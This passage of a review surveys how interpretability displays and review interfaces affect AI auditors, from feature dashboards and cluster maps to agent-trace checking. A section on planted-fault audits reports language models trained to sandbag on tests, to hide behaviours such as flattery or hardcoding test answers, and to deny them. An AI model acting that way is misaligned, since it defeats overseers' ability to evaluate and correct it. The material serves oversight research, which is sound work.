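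Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph choice task with nine networks, 767 features and more than 1,900 online participants. With real photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks. Synthetic images helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. Features in newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet.

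The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the test photographs with less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of the feature's activations, while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were real photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. The features people had understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder one. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that the less extreme photographs triggered a separate kind of response, which would have made the harder test unfair. Activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming a separate group at the top.

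The harder task is more relevant to an audit, because most images a network processes in use activate the feature much less than even a photograph at the 99th percentile does. Someone who has studied only the extremes may know what the feature does in one case out of a thousand and little about the rest.

### Synthetic images that misrepresent a feature

A synthetic image can mislead even when it is the image that activates a feature most. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example about a neuron that detects random noise. Suppose the neuron's activation is the image's probability density when each pixel value is drawn from a bell curve centered on gray. A plain gray square then activates the neuron most. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise image lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 standard deviations from the gray square. An auditor who saw the gray square would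 be unlikely to guess that the neuron detects noise.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could also deliberately make a unit's display differ from what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. The paper presents demonstrations and proofs, without human participants. The researchers added components to an image classifier that responded differently to ordinary photographs and to the images generated during a search for whatever activates a unit most strongly. For a unit that responded to feathers in photographs, the search could then produce an image of a donut. When the researchers altered the synthetic images for the entire last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, they made the synthetic images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

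The researchers say that such deception may rarely be plausible in practice. But it matters when a company gives a finished network to an outside auditor, because normal accuracy would be no evidence that the feature images are trustworthy. They conclude that auditors should not rely on these images for networks they did not train.

They also tested an unaltered network. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as cats, so a good synthetic image for that unit should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores increased only in the last third.

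Geirhos and colleagues infer that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural ones. This is a little too strong as a statement about the images' usefulness, since participants in the first experiment used them to predict responses to photographs far better than chance. Both results can be true, because a synthetic image may contain a pattern that people recognize in photographs even if the network processes the synthetic image differently.

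The proofs concern what the most extreme images can guarantee. Suppose an auditor knows which images activate a feature most and least, and knows both activations, f_max and f_min. For a new image, the safest guess is the midpoint, which can be wrong by up to

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

Without more knowledge of the network, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because two features can share the same strongest and weakest images but respond in opposite ways to many of the images in between. This is true even if the auditor knows that the feature is part of a neural network. This is the worst case, and features in real networks may usually behave less erratically, but the drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

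Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to come up with ideas about a feature but not to confirm them, and always showing real examples as well. They add that a developer can manipulate lists of real examples too.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Real examples have the advantage in the image experiments, but a list of them depends on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list alone would have suggested a clear but different label for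 the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated lists of ten sentences from four collections. Two annotators judged each list. They knew which collection the list came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

| What the ten sentences were | Lists in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
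| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The most worrying result is that the lists for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. These directions were arbitrary combinations of neurons that nobody had reason to think meaningful, so a clear pattern in a list is weak evidence that the network uses that pattern as a concept. Each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

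Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The collections contain different kinds of language, so the top sentences in each come from different regions of BERT's internal space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Finally, some annotators were quick to see patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

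Some directions in BERT probably do have a stable meaning, but readers cannot tell which ones from a list drawn from one collection. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of words and neurons they checked. Only 1.9 percent showed the pattern in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

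The researchers did the annotation themselves, so this is closer to a careful check of their own method than an experiment on how auditors behave. People who didn't know about the problem would probably have been less suspicious.

### A perfect list for a poor feature

Even with one well-chosen collection, a list of the strongest examples can hide two kinds of error. For example, a feature that a dashboard labels "threats of violence" might activate on 1,000 passages in a large collection, of which 300 are threats and 700 are not. If the collection contains 2,000 threats, the feature also misses 1,700 of them.

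| | Threat | Not a threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 1,700 | all other passages | |
| Total | 2,000 | | |

Precision is the share of activating passages that fit the label, and sensitivity is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature:

- precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30 percent
- sensitivity = 300 / 2,000 = 15 percent

Suppose that a feature's 20 strongest activations all come from threats, while the weaker ones often come from sports reports and film plots. A dashboard that shows only the top 20 suggests a precision of 100 percent and gives no information about sensitivity. An auditor who used the feature as an alarm would miss 85 percent of threats, and 70 percent of the alarms would be false.

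Twenty passages chosen at random from the 1,000 would include only about six threats, which would make the low precision obvious. To find the threats that the feature missed, the auditor has to collect threats from another source and check whether the feature responds to them, because none of the missed threats are among the 1,000 passages.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated this kind of check. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that also activated it. Among the features they tested from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, an automated test rated 1,347 as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 (6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (under 2 percent) to a fifth or fewer.

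The imaginary threat feature is therefore extreme but possible. Average sensitivity was high, between 0.85 and 0.94 in the large autoencoders the researchers studied, and lowest in those with the most features. One known cause of low sensitivity is that sparse autoencoders activate as few features as possible. For example, a general mathematics feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is already active.

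A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues tested this with a blinded comparison in which human annotators, including members of the team, judged 102 texts. The annotators rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that had activated it. So most of the failures came from the features rather than from unsuitable texts.

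The averages may be too favorable for an audit. The researchers left out features that were rarely active and features that stopped responding when the texts were shortened. Together, these made up 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders, and a feature for a rare and dangerous behavior could easily be among them. The researchers also compared new texts with a feature's examples rather than its label. In early trials, also giving the language model an automatically written label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too broad. An auditor who trusts a broad label will expect the feature to respond to even more texts than this test covers.

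### What newer dashboards add

SAEfarer, the dashboard that Kerrigan and colleagues built for text classifiers, still shows by default the texts that activate a feature most strongly. It adds a chart of how often the feature reaches each level of activation, a table of the classifier's right and wrong answers on texts that activate the feature, and a box for testing other texts. An auditor could use the box to look for missed threats, one text at a time.

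In a pilot, five doctoral students who worked on interpretability tried the dashboard for 30 minutes. Several wanted to read whole texts because the excerpts left out context they needed. A feature's activation on a word may also depend on earlier words that the excerpt omits, so pasting the excerpt into the test box may not reproduce the activation shown next to it. Some students found features whose behavior they could not reproduce. The pilot collected opinions and did not measure whether the students understood the features.

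Large autoencoders have too many features for anyone to read every list, so language models usually write the labels and automated tests score them. The score's informativeness depends on which texts or images the test includes. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a common scoring method from text to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A language model reads descriptions of five images that strongly activate a feature and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The imaginary threat feature would probably do well on the text version of this test, because its strongest examples are all threats and random passages seldom are. But the test would leave out the weakly activating passages,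 where most of the false alarms are.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that established measures of the interpretability of an autoencoder's features did not correlate with this score or with one another. Two dashboards that each show a single but different measure may therefore rank the same features quite differently.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a broader selection. They divide texts into groups by how strongly they activate a feature, add a group that does not activate it, and give the language model examples from every group. To score the label, a language model guesses which group each of 50 other texts came from. The researchers then built a detector of AI-written text that used only features whose labels scored above 0.7. In one version, discarding the other features lowered a combined measure of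 precision and sensitivity only slightly, from 97.5 to 96.8 percent, on texts similar to the training data.

This selection would probably expose the threat feature's low precision, but not its low sensitivity. If the collection held a million passages, the 1,700 missed threats would be 0.17 percent of the inactive ones, and ten inactive passages chosen at random would include a missed threat less than 2 percent of the time.

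In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize dashboards that show one feature at a time for giving little guidance on which of thousands to inspect. For each feature, their system collects labels from three language models and scores from three tests. It directs experts to the features where their judgment will be most useful. The experts label a small number of features by hand, and the system extends those labels to the rest. It also displays similar features side by side, which can reveal that two features divide one concept arbitrarily, even though each might look clear in its own list.

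Kim and colleagues tried DECODE on 16,384 features with three experts. The system treats agreement among its language models as a sign that a label is reliable. But if the models all read the same unrepresentative examples, they can agree on a wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that the models may share biases, which is why they added the scores, though some scores also depend on language models. As with SAEfarer, a case study can show that experts using the system find problems, but not that they find more than they would with a simpler display.

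### Clusters that depend on the settings

Maps address the problem of scale by fitting thousands of dots on one screen. The two most common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep close neighbors together and give much less weight to larger distances. Both have a setting for roughly how many neighbors to consider for each point, called perplexity in t-SNE. Changing this setting can make clusters appear or disappear.

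In a simplified example, six passages lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. If UMAP links each passage to its two nearest neighbors, the first three link only to one another, and so do the last three. UMAP pulls linked passages together and pushes the others apart, so the map shows two separate clusters. With three neighbors, the passage at 2 also links to the one at 5, and the clusters join even though the data have not changed. Six passages scattered at random could easily leave a gap of this size. Real data have many more points and dimensions, but the number of neighbors affects their maps in a similar way. UMAP also has a setting for the minimum distance between dots, and a low value packs the same group more tightly.

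An auditor could take two separate clusters in a plot for two concepts, or conclude from a single cluster that a network doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful requests. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), UMAP showed two large clusters of real features in the middle layers of a language model, while a method that draws overlapping neighborhoods as a network of linked nodes showed several small ones. In another case, two features related to music albums were nearest neighbors in the original data, but UMAP distorted how close they were.

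The second method isn't neutral either, because by default the tool shrinks the neighborhoods until none contains more than five features, which could break a large cluster into small ones. Yan and colleagues showed that the two views differ but didn't test which one leads people to better conclusions.

A cluster is more credible if it also exists in the original data. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw their four collections of sentences form separate clusters on a UMAP map, so they trained a simple classifier on the original 768 numbers for each sentence. It easily distinguished most of the collections, which confirmed that the separation was not just a product of the map. But the clusters mainly reflected the sentences' sources, and an auditor who didn't know those sources could have mistaken the clusters for concepts that BERT had learned.

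## Trials of complete review interfaces for language models and AI agents

A feature dashboard is usually one of many panels on an auditor's screen. Someone checking a language model or an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by itself) may also see transcripts, screenshots, summaries, risk labels and suggested conclusions. Researchers have begun to test whole interfaces of this kind. These trials resemble current safety audits more closely than experiments with a single heatmap do, but a new interface often changes many things at once, so researchers can't tell which change mattered.

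### Checking an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people used an existing interface, Magentic-UI. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Participants described the trace as long and repetitive.

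The second study compared three ways to summarize a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 with the citations and 15 with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were.

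People who accepted a wrong answer from the agent often wrote that its process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process. This resembles the theory that people judge a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. A flowchart makes it easy to compare the agent's process with one's own, but that comparison can miss a badly executed step in a sensible plan.

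For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if something contradicted it. The new view also listed the agent's assumptions, and clicking an item highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Half of the answers were wrong, and each participant checked four answers with this view and four with the original, spending about five minutes or less on each answer.

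| | Original view | Redesigned view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the redesigned view and 72.9 percent with the original, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper doesn't list the counts in the table, but they can be calculated from its accuracy rates and average ratings. By these counts, people caught the same number of errors with either view but wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the redesigned one.

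People found errors about 15 percent faster with the redesign. This is a medium-sized effect (0.65 standard deviations), but the confidence interval includes zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original view, people who accepted a wrong answer were about 1.4 points less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose cases for a second check. With the redesigned view, that difference disappeared. This evidence is weak because it comes from 11 wrongly accepted answers per view. The interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the calculation assumes that each answer came from a different person.

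The researchers suspect that the green check marks helped raise participants' confidence, but they did not test the marks separately from the links, highlights and lists of assumptions. They prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, that requirement still got a check mark. One participant complained that the marks made the system seem "100% confident". Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the views.

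### When AI helps to write the audit

People checked the agent's work in those studies, but AI can also help with the checking. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, in varying order. One helper suggested messages that might provoke a failure, another flagged failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafted the report.

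With the helpers, the average share of messages that provoked the intended failure rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. The average number of different tactics each student tried also rose, from 2.5 to 3.3. Thirty students did better with the helpers, six did worse, and 35 provoked no failures with or without them.

The AI helped students find more failures, but they did little to check its judgments. The detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted condition, and in 264 of those the student's final record had the same failure category as the detector's. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

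Only 51 of the 310 messages counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 flagged exchanges involved no successful attack. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the detector could flag a different failure from the one the student was trying to provoke. But some students complained that it flagged harmless answers, and students rated 43 percent of the assisted exchanges as high or critical risk, compared with 14 percent when they worked alone. Without an independent verdict on each exchange, we cannot tell how much of the 96 percent agreement was overreliance.

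Students saw the detector's verdict before recording their own, which may have contributed. Many experiments on AI advice instead ask people to answer first. Park and colleagues compared only the complete set of helpers with no helpers, so their results don't distinguish the effect of the verdict's position or wording from the effect of having a verdict at all.

The system also included a dashboard for the company's safety staff, which showed both judgments whenever the student and the detector disagreed. This is a sensible way to preserve human dissent, but it helps only if auditors form their own opinions. The students disagreed with the detector about the category of a flagged failure in just 11 cases. Four practitioners who tried the dashboard wanted more than a list of failures, and asked how much of the system the audit had covered and whether someone could repeat a successful attack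 after the company had fixed the problem.

### The same chart with different numbers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of fraud analysts that kept the drawing fixed and changed the scores, which makes it a useful control for experiments on visual display. The trial used Shapley values, which measure each input's average contribution to a model's output over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one by one.

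Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 10 with no inputs, 30 with only the amount, 20 with only the country, and 60 with both. The amount adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The country adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise from 10 to 60.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to substitute something, such as zero, the average customer's value, or values drawn from other customers. Each rule gives different Shapley values for the same payment and the same model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such rules in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. Everyone saw the same kind of screen, with a risk score, a bar chart and short written reasons, although in some cases it had no explanation.

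None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. The standard errors were between 0.14 and 0.23, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

The explanations had more effect on confidence. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49 to 58 percent. Reviewers found a different version clearest, but its effect on confidence was smaller and statistically uncertain. The abstract overstates the result by calling the rise consistent across explanations. All eight estimated odds ratios were above 1, but the smallest was 1.02. Automatic measures of explanation quality, such as faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people found clear or convincing.

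The models were a logistic regression and a collection of decision trees, not neural networks, but the result suggests that scores alone can change how sure people are. This is another reason to keep the scores identical when comparing displays.

### Explanations that raise confidence, and some that don't

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer by showing them one at a time. In their main experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

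| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate but no more confident after seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong and students had initially disagreed with it, they were right about a third of the time both before and after the explanation, so it did not help them spot errors. The rise in confidence was small, and part of it may have come from considering the same puzzle again, because the explanation always came last and no group was given extra time to think instead.

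The heatmaps used min-max normalization and the JET colormap, blended half and half with the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues tested only this common design, so we don't know whether a better one would have helped. In a follow-up with 100 other students, those who saw a heatmap did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer. Each group had 20 people, so only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

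Explanations did help in a third experiment, in which 80 students answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. Students who saw a language model's written explanation were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5 percent. Readers can check a written argument against the question step by step, which is harder to do with a verbal description of a pattern of shapes. The experiments also used different models and explanations, so the format may not be the only reason the results differed.

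Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen.

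| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all source documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people relied on the AI or how confident they were. Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence documents made up for differences between the explanations. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. Nearly all of them opened at least some of it, whereas in earlier studies only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources. Their interpretation is plausible but untested, because every group had access to the documents.

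The results on confidence may conflict less than they seem to. In the puzzle experiment, each person rated their confidence before and after the explanation, which makes small changes easier to detect. The fact-checking study compared separate groups of about 70 people and was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a rise as small as the one in the puzzle experiment.

The last row of the table shows that people with a written explanation were less likely to read all the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, with two short documents per claim, but an auditor who reads an explanation instead of a long transcript could miss a fault that the explanation leaves out.

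### Looking for planted faults in language models

Safety researchers also run audits in which one group plants a fault in a language model and another has to find it. These resemble the experiments with planted faults in image classifiers, but the auditors can prompt the model as well as inspect its internals.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports one such audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A team of three or four people received five models and had to identify which ones deliberately underperformed on some tests. Two of the models did this, and the rest were harmless. After 160 person-hours in the first phase, the team had classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the underperforming ones.

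The team had evidence against the model it missed. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether the model is being deceptive, and the scores for that model were clearly high on many tests. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them because it was unsure whether they measured deception, and harmless habits of speech in another model also set them off. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterward that looking more closely at which words triggered the probes might have given the team more confidence in some of them, although firm proof would still have been hard to get.

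Many people in the browser-agent studies accepted wrong answers too readily, whereas this team gave too little weight to a correct warning. Showing the probe's scores word by word, next to scores from a model known to be harmless, might have helped. But shading words has its own distortions, such as making long words seem more important, and nobody tested this by giving a second team the same scores in another form.

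The team used sparse autoencoders, the source of many feature dashboards, only after the researchers had revealed which models were faulty. Some features then looked suspicious, but this is weak evidence because the team already knew the answer. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent approach, which shows auditors features through written descriptions, examples that activate them, and interventions that test the effects of changing them.

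The largest comparison of auditing tools used AI auditors instead of people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 percent.

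Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, in which a model was secretly skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder features and in 1 of 16 without them. In another case, a model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. One of the model's active features was labeled as relating to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Like the clinicians who saw highlighted bones outside the lungs, it was shown a useful clue but did not draw the right conclusion.

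Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw lists of features were too long and noisy for the agent, so they showed it only places in the text where the active features shared a theme. This is a display choice, even though no human sees the result. They refined such choices with quick automatic checks for relevant clues in the output, and did not run full audits with different presentations. Making the continuation tool easier to use had a large effect, since the agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write the openings itself. But this changed which evidence the agent collected, not how the evidence looked. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind today's strongest models, and the researchers expect that more capable agents may need less help.

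Neither these two audits nor the interface trials measured how the display of a language model's internal evidence affects human auditors. Measuring this would require showing people the same model, with the same planted fault and the same feature activations or probe scores, in two displays assigned at random. Researchers could then compare how many faults people find, how many harmless models they wrongly flag, and how confident they are when they are wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest, because they showed people the same agent's work in two views. But the new view added information as well as changing the layout, and it showed the agent's actions rather than the model's internal evidence.

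Sheshadri and colleagues have released models that such an experiment could use. Human auditors are harder to find, because nobody can search for the same fault again after learning the answer. But there are 14 hidden behaviors, so each person could audit several models, half in each display, without meeting the same behavior twice.

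## Display standards: precedents, current rules and candidates for safety audits

Nobody has yet shown which display helps auditors find the most faults, but someone still has to choose the colors and scales for the audits being done now. Radiologists, brain researchers and earth scientists have been making similar choices for much longer, and some of those choices have become standards or published guidance.

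### Gray values in radiology

Hospitals often show one scan on several screens, and the same pixel value can look light gray on one and almost black on another. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026), part of the DICOM standard for exchanging medical images, addresses this by fixing how bright a screen should be for each gray value. It uses just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in brightness that an average person can see in a simple test pattern. The committee started at a very dark level, 0.05 candela per square meter, and repeatedly added the difference that is just noticeable at that level:

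Lⱼ₊₁ = Lⱼ + ΔLⱼ.

Here Lⱼ is the brightness at level j, and ΔLⱼ is the smallest visible increase from Lⱼ. The scale has 1,023 levels and ends at about 4,000 candelas per square meter, brighter than the light boxes radiologists use for mammograms.

The steps differ in physical size. The first, from 0.0500 to 0.0547, raises luminance by 9 percent, while those near the top raise it by about 0.65 percent. A calibrated screen spreads its gray values evenly over the levels it can show, so equal steps in gray value look roughly equal. By the standard's formula, a screen that ranges from 1 to 100 candela per square meter covers about 405 levels, and its middle gray is about 18 candela per square meter instead of 50.

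Steps between gray levels look exactly equal only for the test pattern, a small striped square on a plain background. The committee acknowledges that probably no single function could make them look equal in every medical image. The standard applies only to grayscale images and does not define how closely a screen must match the function to conform.

Calibration also may not make doctors more accurate. *Consumer-grade displays can tackle image viewing* (Ridley, 2014) reports on an experiment in which six radiologists read 76 chest X-rays on three screens. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with and without DICOM calibration. An experiment with six readers cannot rule out a small benefit, and other kinds of scan may depend more on faint contrasts. Still, a standard can make images consistent without measurably changing the conclusions people draw from them.

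A similar standard for saliency maps would govern only the last step, in which the display converts pixel values to light. If normalization had already made the maps of two very different networks look alike, a display that met the standard would still show them as alike.

### Faint results in brain imaging

Brain researchers usually color only the places where a test statistic exceeds a threshold and leave the rest gray. Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that ran the sandbagging audit, argue that researchers should highlight the strongest results without hiding the others. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with transparent thresholding, in which results above the threshold are opaque and outlined, and weaker results fade gradually.

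In one of their examples, opacity below the threshold is proportional to the square of the test statistic. With a threshold of 3, a place with a value of 2.9 has an opacity of (2.9/3)², or 93 percent, and one with a value of 1.5 has an opacity of 25 percent. The usual method would hide both.

Small changes in the data can therefore greatly alter a conventional picture. When Taylor and colleagues removed one person at a time from a study of 47 people, the number of highlighted clusters fell by 25 percent in one case and rose by 18 percent in another, while the transparent maps hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues also redrew results from a project in which about 70 teams had analyzed the same brain scans. The teams seemed to disagree when the maps used a hard threshold, but the transparent maps showed that most teams had found the same pattern at different strengths.

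These examples show that hard thresholds can hide agreement, but they are not experiments with readers. Some researchers told Taylor and colleagues that transparent maps would complicate a paper's story or leave clinicians without definite regions. The group replies that the outlines still mark the same regions as before, and that clinicians should see the evidence and decide for themselves. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that people read the faint areas as weak evidence rather than seeing more activity everywhere.

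Transparent thresholding would suit saliency maps, where a faint highlight on a notch or a hospital tag may be the most important finding. It would also leave the photograph visible wherever scores are low, whereas a JET overlay tints those areas blue. People tend to read more opaque areas as larger values, so they would probably understand the fading without much explanation.

### Color in scientific figures

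Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, ask scientists to use perceptually uniform colormaps with a steady change in lightness. They recommend diverging colormaps for data centered on a value such as zero, and a color bar on every figure. They also advise scientists to pay attention to the background and not to stretch or squeeze part of a finished colormap, because this makes its steps uneven.

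They calculate that JET can distort data by more than 7 percent of the displayed range. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, similarly warns that flat spots in a colormap, where the color hardly seems to change, can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 might be invisible.

Accessibility is another reason for the guidance. Crameri and colleagues cite estimates that 8 percent of men and 0.5 percent of women have a color vision deficiency. At that rate, a team of ten men has a 57 percent chance of including at least one person with a deficiency, so an audit team should not assume that everyone can tell red from green.

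Crameri and colleagues want scientists to stop using rainbow colormaps altogether. The evidence from readers doesn't support a complete ban, because they did better with a rainbow when they had to find an exact value or the map that differed from the others. The calculations by Crameri and colleagues measure differences between colors, not the conclusions people draw.

Getting people to follow such guidance is hard. Christen and colleagues note that mapmakers had settled on darker colors for larger values by the end of the 19th century, yet map experts in their study trusted rainbow images more than their own ratings of the colormap would suggest. Good software defaults may therefore be more effective than training. Crameri and colleagues mention that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was taking a related approach by developing a small set of approved colormaps for its reports.

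### Documentation for saliency methods

In *Saliency Cards* (2022), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues propose a standard information sheet for each attribution method. They reviewed 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods, and chose ten attributes for the sheet. These cover how the method works, how its scores respond to changes in the network or data, and how people perceive the result.

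For example, a card records whether a method always gives the same map for the same input. LIME and SHAP may not, because they rely on random sampling. A radiologist the researchers interviewed worried that such variation could shift a highlight across a small but medically important area. A model developer saw the variation as useful, because several maps might reveal several reasons for one answer.

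A card also lists settings that can change the result, including the black baseline that integrated gradients usually uses. In an X-ray, black pixels can carry information, such as a sign of a fracture, but this baseline would mark them as unimportant.

In nine interviews, Boggust and colleagues found that people had often chosen methods that were popular or familiar. With the cards, the interviewees compared methods by what their task required. The interviews did not test whether this led to better audits. A card for Grad-CAM applies to every Grad-CAM map, so an auditor still needs to know how the software drew the map on the screen.

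### What AI rules say about explanation displays

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. As adopted in 2024, neither article specifies a colormap, scale or layout for explanations.

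Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these requirements. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a date of August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices.

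Danish Standards says the delay was partly meant to have technical standards and guidelines ready before the requirements apply. Those documents could include rules for displays. Until they do, a company could try to satisfy Article 13 with a separately normalized JET overlay, and an inspector with no drawing rule to check it against would have to judge whether people can interpret it.

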